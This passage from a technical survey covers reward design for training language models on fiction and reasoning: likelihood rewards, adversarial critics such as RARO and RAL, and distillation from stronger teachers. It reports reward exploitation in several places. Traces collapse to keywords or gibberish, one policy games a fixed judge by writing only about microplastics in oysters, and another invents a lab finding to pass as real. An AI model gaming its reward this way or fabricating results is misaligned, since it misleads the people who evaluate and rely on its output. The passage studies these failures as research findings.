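The Jensen bound suggests a further reason, which applies especially to fiction. Suppose writers answer the Hiro prompt with four plots equally often, and consider only the probability of getting the reference's plot right. A model that writes no plan gives it 1/4, for a log-probability of −1.39. Another model picks one of the four plots at random in its trace, then follows it with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Overall it is just as likely to write the reference's plot.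 But its average log-probability reward is

0.25 · log 0.97 + 0.75 · log 0.01 = −3.46

so training would push it to stop planning. JEPO with four traces reduces the penalty, giving −2.21, but doesn't remove it. In mathematics a trace can work out which answer is right. Nothing in the Hiro prompt reveals which plot a particular writer chose, and a trace that commits to one is usually wrong.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three fixes. The first strengthened the KL penalty, and the second subtracted reward for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum, set between 100 and 500 tokens. Both kept the traces longer but made the reference outputs less probable. For the third, before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to write the reference outputs after its own traces, so that a trace in the context would no longer disturb it. Traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens,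 but the model still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

### Two studies that found better stories

Gurung and Lapata got a more encouraging result with novels. They bought 30 books published in 2024 or later and used 22, with 1,004 chapters, for training. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and then writes a detailed plan, which is passed to a frozen copy of the same model. In training, this copy computes the perplexity of the real next chapter, and in testing it writes a new chapter.

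The reward depends on how much the plan lowers the perplexity. An improvement below 0.05% earns 0, one below 1% earns 0.5, one below 2% earns 0.9, and anything larger earns 1. The improvements were small even after training, ranging from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

People who work in creative writing preferred chapters from the trained planner to chapters written without a plan in 76.5% of cases, and to chapters written from the untrained model's plans in 64.7%. Each comparison used only 20 pairs, and the percentages correspond to 13 and 11 wins out of 17, presumably after dropping ties. If readers had no preference, the trained planner would still win at least 11 of 17 about one time in six. The comparisons are therefore reasonable evidence that planning helped, but weak evidence that training improved the plans. In a separate check that supports the reward,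 the perplexity improvement correlated with readers' preferences at 0.33 across 60 comparisons. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since reused the reward and the task.

*NOVER* also reports better stories on SS-GEN, a dataset of short stories that explain social situations to autistic children. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 50.8% after *NOVER* training and 37.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same stories. However, Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 67.7% without either kind of training.

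*NOVER* also reports that traces collapsed. With only the format and perplexity rewards, some runs reduced the trace to a keyword, while others produced ever longer garbled text. *NOVER* stabilised training by computing the perplexity with a slowly updated copy of the policy, rewarding traces extra when they are shorter and yield lower perplexity than others in the group, and giving no reward to outputs in the wrong format. Its perplexity formula also favours longer traces, because it divides the average negative log-probability by 1 + log |z|, where |z| is the trace's length. For example, with an average log-probability of −1.11 per token, the adjusted perplexity is 1.42 after a 9-token trace and 1.17 after a 474-token trace.

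The method can reinforce only what the policy already produces. When questions had a false premise and the model should have declined to answer, *NOVER* scored lower than supervised fine-tuning (23.4% vs. 29.7%) because the base model hardly ever declined.

### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences matter more than others.

Gurung and Lapata measure improvement over a baseline. The baseline is the same for every trace written for a prompt, so subtracting it has no effect under GRPO, as *NOVER* also points out. The subtraction therefore can't be why their model kept planning, but the thresholds could matter. Under a plain log-probability reward, a long trace that slightly lowers the probability of the good output earns less than a short one that lowers it less, so the policy learns to write short traces. Under VR-CLI both earn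 0, as does an empty plan, so the policy gains nothing by giving up planning.

Gurung and Lapata's use of a frozen copy is a more important difference. The copy cannot learn the references, so the policy can earn a reward only by writing a better plan. In Meta's experiments, the fine-tuning term teaches the policy the style and vocabulary of the references, which raised the log-probability of proofs by about 0.17 per token. A perplexity improvement of 1.68% corresponds to an increase of only 0.017 per token. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that learning the references offers far more reward than planning does.

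Planning is also less risky in their task because the synopsis, which averages 7.4% of the chapter's length, states roughly what happens next. The policy can fill in details that follow from the synopsis and the characters, whereas with a two-line Hiro prompt it would have to guess the plot.

A larger training budget may explain why JEPO did better in its own paper. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs. At both sizes, JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data. Each pass takes more compute with JEPO, however, because it generates four traces for every prompt and fine-tuning generates none. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that these JEPO runs were about ten times as long as theirs. Tang and colleagues also used 64 to 128 prompts per update instead of 8, and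 a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵. A larger budget is a less likely explanation for the better results on novels, given how few chapters Gurung and Lapata had.

The measure of success may explain much of the rest. Meta's study and JEPO's proof experiments report only the likelihood of the references, and nobody judged what the models wrote. The fine-tuning term helps on that measure. When Tang and colleagues removed it, leaving something close to VR-CLI, the likelihood of held-out proofs levelled off at a lower value. Readers may care about other things. Gurung and Lapata's fine-tuned model wrote repetitive chapters, and readers preferred the trained planner's chapters 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline, though, because it learned from a thousand chapters, which are few enough to overfit. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which had an author's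 complete works to learn from, beat human writers in short excerpts.

None of these studies changes one factor at a time. The most useful missing experiment would train models on next-chapter prediction with and without the synopsis, and with the generator frozen or learning, and have readers compare the chapters. Until someone runs it, the safest setting for a likelihood reward is one where the prompt largely determines the content and a frozen model computes the reward. In any setting, tracking the trace length and the reference's likelihood after an empty trace takes little compute. If the length falls to a few tokens, or the reference is just as likely after an empty trace as after a generated one, the run has become a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses more compute than it needs.

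### Long traces and the policy's own output

Long traces cause a different problem. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, measured probability rewards on two question-answering benchmarks. As traces grew longer, those ending in right and wrong answers earned increasingly similar rewards, and the variation within each group shrank. GRPO then magnifies whatever noise is left. Their theoretical argument starts from the identity

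log π(y* | x, z) = log π(z, y* | x) − log π(z | x)

For long texts, both terms on the right are close to values that depend mainly on length, so their difference gives little information about the particular trace. The proof assumes that the remaining differences between traces also average out. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

The remedy avoids prompts likely to produce such groups and penalises length when the rewards are close together. It beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks with checkable answers, by up to 4.0 points. When outputs are long, traces already tend to disappear, and a length penalty could make this worse.

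*GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the reasoning trace but uses the log-likelihood of the right answer to make a verifier's yes-or-no reward more fine-grained. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) instead measures how probable the reference is given the policy's own answer, so the reward depends on what the policy wrote. This gives partial credit to an answer that is nearly right. It would help less with fiction, because one good story doesn't make a different one much more probable.

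In one experiment, *NOVER* avoids depending on a single reference story. The policy writes a story in place of the reasoning trace, then assesses it, and the reward is based on the likelihood of a reference text built from the dataset's rubrics. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on SS-GEN rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human annotators preferred the new stories on all six criteria. The rubrics suit this method because they define a social story quite precisely, including the ratio of descriptive sentences to sentences that give guidance.

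## Training a critic to tell good outputs from the model's own

A likelihood reward does not score the story the policy writes. The same pairs of prompt and reference output can instead train a critic, a model that learns to distinguish the references from the policy's outputs. The policy receives a reward when the critic classifies its output as a reference, so a story whose plot differs from the reference's can still receive the full reward.

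The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward under which an expert's behaviour scores highest, then trains the policy on that reward. For the Hiro prompt, the expert is the person whose story readers voted up.

### From expert outputs to a reward

*Escaping the Verifier* applies this idea to reasoning, with a method called RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Each reward r has its own best policy, so the researchers look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's outputs most probable. The gradient for improving r is

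(1/β) · (average of ∇r over the expert's outputs − average of ∇r over the policy's outputs)

Each round of training therefore first updates the critic to score the expert's outputs higher and the policy's lower, then trains the policy on the new scores with GRPO. This needs only samples from the policy and avoids the sum over all possible traces that JEPO has to approximate.

The simplest choice for r is the probability, according to a critic, that a single output came from the expert. The best possible critic would compute

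D(x, y) = p_expert(y | x) / (p_expert(y | x) + p_policy(y | x))

Suppose the god relents at the end of 30% of human stories and 10% of the policy's, and the stories are otherwise alike. The critic gives a story with that ending a score of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, so the policy learns to write more of them. Once 30% of the policy's stories end that way, the score falls to 0.5, and the critic does no better than chance. If the reward is a sampled verdict of 1 or 0, some stories still get a 1 at random, and GRPO reinforces them. The researchers found that this made training with a single-output critic unstable.

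### One round of training

RARO shows the critic the expert's output and the policy's output for the same prompt. The critic writes its reasoning, then names the output it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards are:

R_policy = 1 if the critic names the policy's output, τ_pol for a tie, 0 otherwise

R_critic = 1 if the critic names the expert's output, τ_crit for a tie, 0 otherwise

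For poetry, RARO sets τ_pol to 0.6 and τ_crit to 0.5. With those values, four attempts at the Hiro story might have a mean reward of 0.4. RARO subtracts this mean from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Output the critic names | Policy's reward | Policy's advantage | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the human story | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | tie | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
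| 3 | the policy's story | 1 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | the human story | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |

Seeing an expert output and a policy output together lets the critic compare them, and the tie option means it doesn't have to guess when it can't tell them apart. On mathematics, the critic's reward for a tie (τ_crit) was 0.55, so calling a tie gives a higher expected reward whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. If the policy matched the expert, the critic would do best by calling every pair a tie. Each policy output would then receive a reward of 0.6, so every advantage would be zero and lucky or unlucky guesses by the critic would no longer change the policy.

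In RARO, one model serves as both policy and critic, with different prompts, and each update trains it on both roles. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer of the policy's earlier outputs. Without these, the critic could lose the ability to detect an earlier exploit, and the policy could start using it again. A training step took 15 to 32% longer than with an automatic verifier, and RARO also needed more steps.

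### Results on sums and poems

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given integers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and RARO used only their final answers as demonstrations. The poetry task uses about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 also judged the policy's poems against the originals for 256 held-out prompts. All figures are percentages.

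| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on the expert outputs | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with self-written rationales | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| preference training, expert output over the model's own | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| likelihood reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| automatic verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | none exists |

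RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that training with a verifier gave over the untrained model on Countdown, and 60% on DeepMath. The Countdown model learned to search. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 expressions that failed before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). It wrongly called 36 "too low" during the search, but the critic did not penalize this because it receives only the final expression. Allowing the model 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,048 raised its accuracy to 61.3% without further training, whereas the SFT model stayed at 40.7%.

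Pairing the model's answer with the correct one may make the mathematics results look better than they would be without a known answer. The critic can often call a tie when the two answers match. It still has to work out which is right when they differ, but the pairing is closer to a verifier than anything available for poems.

The likelihood baseline on poetry was also weak. The researchers tried two versions and reported the better one. The first multiplied the log-probability of the reference by 0.1 and set a floor of −1, so every reference with a log-probability below −10 earned the same reward. Almost any whole poem falls below that, so only the second version, which used perplexity, gave a useful signal.

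To test the parts of the method, the researchers removed one at a time from the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Part removed | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.3% | steady improvement |
| shared weights | 39.4% | |
| tie option | 38.6% | |
| pairing | 36.9% | the policy's reward varied much more |
| critic's reasoning | 35.9% | the critic called everything a tie |
| replay buffer | 35.4% | the critic's reward oscillated, then it called everything a tie |

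SFT scored 35.7%, so removing either the replay buffer or the critic's reasoning eliminated RARO's advantage. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which makes the benefit of shared weights uncertain. The researchers ran these tests only on mathematics, although training was less stable on poetry, where the model's and critic's rewards oscillated.

### Does the critic learn quality or style?

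The rise in win rate on poetry from 5.9% to 25.0% is too large to be chance, and the win rate grew with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5B parameters to 17.2% at 3B. However, even the 7B model lost three quarters of its comparisons, and GPT-5 judged the poems, with no human readers. Several strong models performed near or below chance in Ying and colleagues' test of literary taste, so GPT-5's preference is limited evidence of quality.

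Another result in the paper raises doubts about the critic. The researchers had the policy write several answers and used the trained critic to pick a winner by knockout tournament. On DeepMath at 7B, with 16 answers per problem, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 68.4%. On poetry, the same procedure left the 7B model's win rate unchanged at 25.0%. A critic that had learned what makes a poem good should have picked better ones, unless the poems hardly differed. In one critique in the paper, the critic chooses a poem whose line breaks give it "a more static and inventive feeling", which is hard to interpret as a standard of quality.

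A critic can use any difference between good outputs and the model's own to tell them apart, and the easiest to find may be length, formatting or a frequently used word. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training policies on a critic's score alone. In one task, the policy repaired faulty programs, and the references were fixes by human programmers, who usually change only a few tokens. The policy learned to make small edits but did not fix more bugs. In another task, the references were highly rated stories from r/WritingPrompts, and training on the critic's score barely raised the policy's win rate against human stories.

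The critic was more useful alongside a reward for quality. Damani and colleagues gave a story the critic's score if an LLM judge preferred it to the human story, and zero otherwise. The win rate, measured with a different and stronger final judge, rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's reward alone achieved a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The critic penalises such habits because anything the policy does much more often than people do helps the critic identify its outputs. A critic might therefore counter the loss of variety that preference rewards cause.

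Training was steadier when the critic read a language model's description of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the whole story. When it read whole stories, the critic relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The story models wrote no reasoning traces, so the study shows what a critic rewards but not whether the reward improves planning.

### Damaging the expert's reasoning

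Another way to stop a critic from relying on style is to show it bad examples in the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for reasoning traces. They altered numbers and flipped plus and minus signs in expert solutions to school mathematics problems. For medical and scientific questions, they had a language model write plausible arguments for wrong answers. The critic learned to reject these traces even though they sounded like the expert.

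They also put some of the policy's text on the good side. A policy trace counted as good if it reached the same answer as the expert's trace, and as bad otherwise. The critic estimates the probability D that a token, read with everything before it, belongs to a good trace, and the token's reward is

v = log D − log(1 − D)

A token with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.2, one with D = 0.5 gets 0, and one with D = 0.2 gets −1.4. In principle, rewarding each token can show where an argument goes wrong, not just whether its conclusion is good. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward was within seven tokens of the error up to 86.1% of the time, compared with 56.0% by chance.

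The token-level rewards were less reliable for training. Scoring only the end of the trace worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, it gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 38.4% when the critic scored every token and 70.1% for SFT on the expert traces. Errors in the critic's scores for individual tokens added noise to the reward.

In an ablation with a 3B model, the precaution that mattered most was the check for matching answers, which raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding damaged traces left accuracy at 56 to 58%, but it improved the critic's ability to pick the best of several solutions, and the reward's correlation with correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

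Most of the gain in training therefore came from comparing final answers, which is close to having a verifier and can't be done for a story. The method also needs the expert's reasoning traces, which published stories lack. Damaged examples would be easier to adapt to fiction. For instance, one could delete the scene that sets up a twist in a well-liked story and train the critic to prefer the original. Fanconi and colleagues didn't test any open-ended tasks, so it is unknown whether this would work.

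### Larger critics

RARO's largest model had 7 billion parameters. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific, 2026) comes closest to a larger run. Its method, RAL, trains a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. The judge reads one output at a time and, without writing any reasoning, computes the probability that the output is a reference, which is used as the reward.

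This single-output design was abandoned in RARO, but it matched automatic verifiers when the judge was large enough. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Countdown, where they are average rewards multiplied by 100.

| Task and policy size | Verifier | Judge of the policy's size | Larger judge | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-digit multiplication, 0.6B | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 0.5 |
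| Countdown written as code, 1.7B | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 44.9 |
| molecular formulas, 8B | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 94.5 |

RAL matched the runs that used a verifier, but it trained for longer and so used more computation. Plain SFT did better than every other method on molecular formulas.

RAL may not need pairing because its reward is a probability rather than a sampled verdict, and using a probability reduces noise, as it does in VeriFree. In the multiplication task, the judge's accuracy fell almost to chance, but its scores still tended to be higher for answers closer to the truth. The studies also differ in model family and critic size, and neither compares the two designs with everything else equal.

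Bou and colleagues also showed why the critic has to keep learning. They prompted a policy to write a plausible research abstract but didn't specify a field, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. The policy earned ever higher rewards when trained against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that trained alongside it, the policy moved to biomedical topics, and its abstracts were about as varied at the end of training as at the start.

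Their most realistic test was to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant proposal from its title. A 32B policy was trained against a 235B judge on about 20,000 real abstracts. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The policy's abstracts fooled five LLM judges 35% of the time on average, compared with at most 4% both before training and after SFT. They fooled people who had or were studying for biomedical PhDs 55% of the time, where 50% would mean people couldn't tell the two apart.

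The untrained policy fooled the human evaluators 44% of the time. The trained policy fooled them 55% of the time, with a margin of error of nine points either way, so it is uncertain whether training raised this rate. GPT-5.6 Sol fooled them 37% of the time, but it had not trained on the real abstracts.

A critic that rewards outputs for resembling real ones also rewards made-up findings. Given only a title about ageing bone marrow, the trained policy wrote an abstract that said "We uncovered Zfp335 as a critical regulator", as though reporting a laboratory result. The abstract fooled all five LLM judges and most of the human evaluators. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, which would at least let the judge check the abstract's claims against them.

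## Distilling reasoning from a stronger model

Every reward described so far has flaws that a policy can exploit. Distillation needs no reward, because the student only learns to predict a stronger model's traces and stories. The main objection is that a student can't become better than the teacher it imitates. This is true of the training objective under certain assumptions, but there are several ways around it.

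### From prompts to a trained student

Distillation has four steps: choose prompts, sample traces and outputs from the teacher, filter them, and fine-tune the student on what remains. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested the choices at each step in more than 1,000 experiments. For each experiment, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

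The choice of questions made a large difference. Programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, while a mixture of 16 sources gave 36.4. Keeping only questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long responses, raised the average by 4 to 6 points over a random selection. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, and allowed a much larger dataset.

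Filtering the answers didn't help. Training on all 63,200 sampled answers to mathematics questions gave an average score of 41.9, compared with 41.6 for a random half and 40.0 for a half that GPT had verified. The final dataset has 1.2 million unfiltered examples. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

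The filtering result is encouraging for stories because it suggests that a student model can learn useful habits from traces whose outcomes nobody has checked. The advice to use few sources is less likely to apply to stories, because the benchmarks score answers for correctness, and a student trained on only one kind of writing prompt may write only one kind of story.

### The ceiling, stated exactly

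Let p_T be the teacher's distribution over traces and outputs for a prompt, and p_S the student's. With unlimited samples from the teacher, SFT minimises

−E_T[log p_S(z, y | x)] = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

where E_T is the average over the teacher's samples. H(p_T), the teacher's entropy, doesn't depend on the student. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible student under this objective therefore writes exactly what the teacher writes, equally often, and its average quality equals the teacher's by any measure.

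Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version for several teachers, which they call experts. If each example comes from an expert picked at random, the student learns the average of the experts' distributions. Its average reward is then the average of theirs, so at least one expert does as well as the student or better.

The ceiling applies to the student's average performance, so single outputs can be better than the teacher's typical one. The proof also assumes that the student fits the data perfectly and samples in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. In practice, most students stop well below the ceiling. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers, and all 55 models scored below their teachers in mathematics, by at least 2.2 points. For students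 like these, learning more of what the teacher can do matters more than surpassing it.

### Keeping only the best samples

The most direct way for a student to surpass its teacher is to train on a better distribution of outputs than the teacher's own. If a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct ones, every solution the student trains on is correct.

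For stories, a judge has to make the selection. Suppose 30% of the teacher's stories about Hiro are good and the rest are flat. The teacher writes four, a judge picks a winner by knockout, and the student trains on the winner and its trace. Each round of the knockout changes the share g of good stories to

g² + 2g(1 − g)a

where a is the probability that the judge picks the good story over a flat one. The result after two rounds depends heavily on a:

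| Judge | Accuracy a | Good stories in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 100% | 76% |
| as accurate as the best prompted judge in *LitBench* | 73% | 51% |
| barely better than guessing | 53% | 33% |
| random | 50% | 30% |

A perfect judge fails only when all four stories are flat, which happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. With a random judge, generating four stories takes four times the compute, but the chosen story still has only a 30% chance of not being flat, the same as with no selection. The 73% figure is for stories by people, and the same judge performed at chance on stories by models, so the real gain could be close to the bottom of the table. Selection is also limited to what the teacher writes, so if none of its stories has a surprising ending, the student won't see one.

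### Averaging out errors

Zhang and colleagues studied another exception, which needs no judge. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks tokens, and at a temperature near zero it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose a chess player finds the best of nine moves 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other eight at random. A student that learns these probabilities will also find the best move 60% of the time if it samples in proportion to them, but it will find the best move every time if it always picks the most probable one, because each of the other moves has a probability of only 5%.

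Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the moves of online chess games, without telling them the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating. They attribute this to the stronger players' moves being less varied, which leaves fewer random errors to cancel out. They also note that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond any human expert.

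Several teachers can complement each other in the same way. Suppose one teacher always finds the best of ten outputs for comedy prompts and guesses at random for horror, and another does the reverse. Their average gives the best output a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. A student that learns this average and samples at low temperature therefore picks the best output in both genres, although each teacher does so only 55% of the time overall.

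This argument requires a single best output, which fiction lacks. If 40% of the teacher's stories give Hiro a clever trick and no other plot is as common, a student that always follows its most probable plot will use the trick every time. And if two teachers overuse the same phrases, averaging them will make the student more certain to use those phrases. With several teachers, it is better to send each prompt to the one that handles its genre best. This requires only rough knowledge of the teachers' strengths, and the student's average quality can then exceed any single teacher's, even at normal temperature.

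### What the student already knows

A short fine-tuning run leaves much of a model's earlier knowledge in place, whereas the ceiling also assumes that all of the student's ability comes from the teacher. In Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and students of several sizes trained on them. The 3B model itself averaged 39.4 on five benchmarks after this training, and the 32B model averaged 53.0. The difference must have come from what the larger student could already do. A student might likewise combine a teacher's habit of revising plots with knowledge the teacher lacks, but the experiment doesn't test this.

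Imitating a stronger model doesn't easily supply knowledge that the student lacks. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mainly of conversations with ChatGPT. The models learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But their answers were often wrong, and the models didn't improve on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. Using a larger base model helped, but training on more conversations didn't.

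Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers brought a student model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. The broader result is still a warning for anyone distilling essays or reports, because readers' ratings may be the only test available there.

Those examples contained no long reasoning traces, and adding traces changed the results in mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* compares more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with SFT on 800,000 examples from R1, both starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

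| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On every benchmark, the student scored higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning and lower than its teacher. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the student's AIME score to 83.3, above the teacher's score for a single attempt, but majority voting also raised the teacher's score, to 86.7.

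*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for the student's advantage. It counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. By this measure, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model stayed well above its base model, which suggests that it had learned new ways of reasoning. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, mostly increased how often the model produced solutions that the base model could already find.

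Distillation doesn't always outperform reinforcement learning, and the outcome depends on how well each method is carried out. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the distilled 32B model with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, a later model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, against 91.4% for the distilled model. Another model trained by reinforcement learning reached only 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy.

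### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A developer can also distil first and then use reinforcement learning. The second stage doesn't train the model to imitate, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek skipped this stage for its distilled models to show the effect of distillation alone, but expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially.

For stories, the second stage needs a reward, and the reward's faults affect what the model learns. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* describes SFT as crucial for tasks such as creative writing. Distillation teaches the student a reasonable way to plan before it trains on an unreliable reward, so the second stage can be short. But distillation doesn't guarantee better prose. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that distillation from R1 raised models' overall scores but lowered some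 models' scores for text generation.

### Choosing a teacher

The strongest model available is often not the best teacher. In the *OpenThoughts* experiments on mathematics questions, a student trained on QwQ-32B's traces averaged 44.2 and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's averaged 41.6, although R1 itself scored higher than QwQ on several of the benchmarks, in one case by 23%. Guha and colleagues did not establish why QwQ-32B was the better teacher.

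Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across many models. Each teacher wrote traces for 5,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for some of the teachers and students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
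| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better 3B student than a teacher almost 30 times its size. Yang and colleagues think that a good trace should be new to the student but not alien to it. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

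(sum of the tokens' ranks) / (sum of the tokens' surprisals)

A token's surprisal is −log of the probability the student assigns it, and its rank is its position in the student's list of likely next tokens. The ratio is rank divided by surprisal. A token with rank 1 and probability 0.9 has a ratio of 1 / 0.105 = 9.5, one with rank 2 and probability 0.1 has a ratio of 2 / 2.30 = 0.87, and one with rank 100 and probability 0.001 has a ratio of 100 / 6.91 = 14.5. Selecting for a low ratio therefore favours traces with many tokens that the student ranks second or third.

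The ratio's rank correlation with the students' scores after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Average surprisal predicted those scores less well because it favoured traces from which the student had little left to learn. Computing the ratio requires only one pass of each trace through the student and no check of the answer, so it would be easy to do for traces about stories. But the evidence that the ratio predicts a student's improvement comes from mathematics.

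### Can a teacher be too strong?

Researchers call a mismatch between a strong teacher and a weak student the capacity gap. Li and colleagues found that the smallest students learned more from simpler traces. A 0.5B student averaged 19.5 after training on short traces and 14.8 after training on long ones, while a 32B student averaged 59.3 with short traces and 73.0 with long ones. The 0.5B student also did better with a 3B teacher than with a 72B one (20.4 against 16.9). A 3B student scored 45.9 when trained on one part long traces to four parts short ones, better than with either kind alone.

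Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated these experiments and added the missing comparison with the student's score before distillation. Distillation had lowered the score in most cases, so comparing teachers had mostly shown which one lowered it less.

They then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, and used every example each teacher solved. Distillation now usually helped. Smaller teachers still worked better for the smallest students on eight of 11 tasks, but teachers with short traces worked better on only two of ten. When one teacher was much stronger than the other, its students were as good or better. Most of the stronger teacher's advantage came from solving more problems, which gave its students more examples. The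 test sets were small and most results come from single runs, so the counts are approximate.

The practical advice is to measure the student before distillation and to choose the stronger teacher only when it is much stronger. The teacher can also be adapted to the student. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty for redundant length, to make a teacher's traces easier for its student to imitate before ordinary distillation.

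### Having the teacher mark the student's own traces

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on traces that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the drawback that the student learns in contexts the teacher often reaches, rather than those the student reaches itself. For example, a good teacher may never write a plot that gets stuck, so its traces may never show the student how to fix one.

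On-policy distillation has the student write the trace. The teacher then computes the probability of each token, given everything the student has written so far. A common version uses the difference as a reward for each token:

A_n = log p_T(token n | what came before) − log p_S(token n | what came before)

Suppose the student begins a story with "Hiro opened", and it gave "opened" a probability of 0.4 while the teacher gives it 0.1. The token's reward is log(0.1 / 0.4) = −1.39. If the student had instead written "skipped", to which it gave a probability of 0.1 and the teacher 0.4, the reward would have been +1.39. Each token gets its own reward, whereas GRPO gives one number to the whole output.

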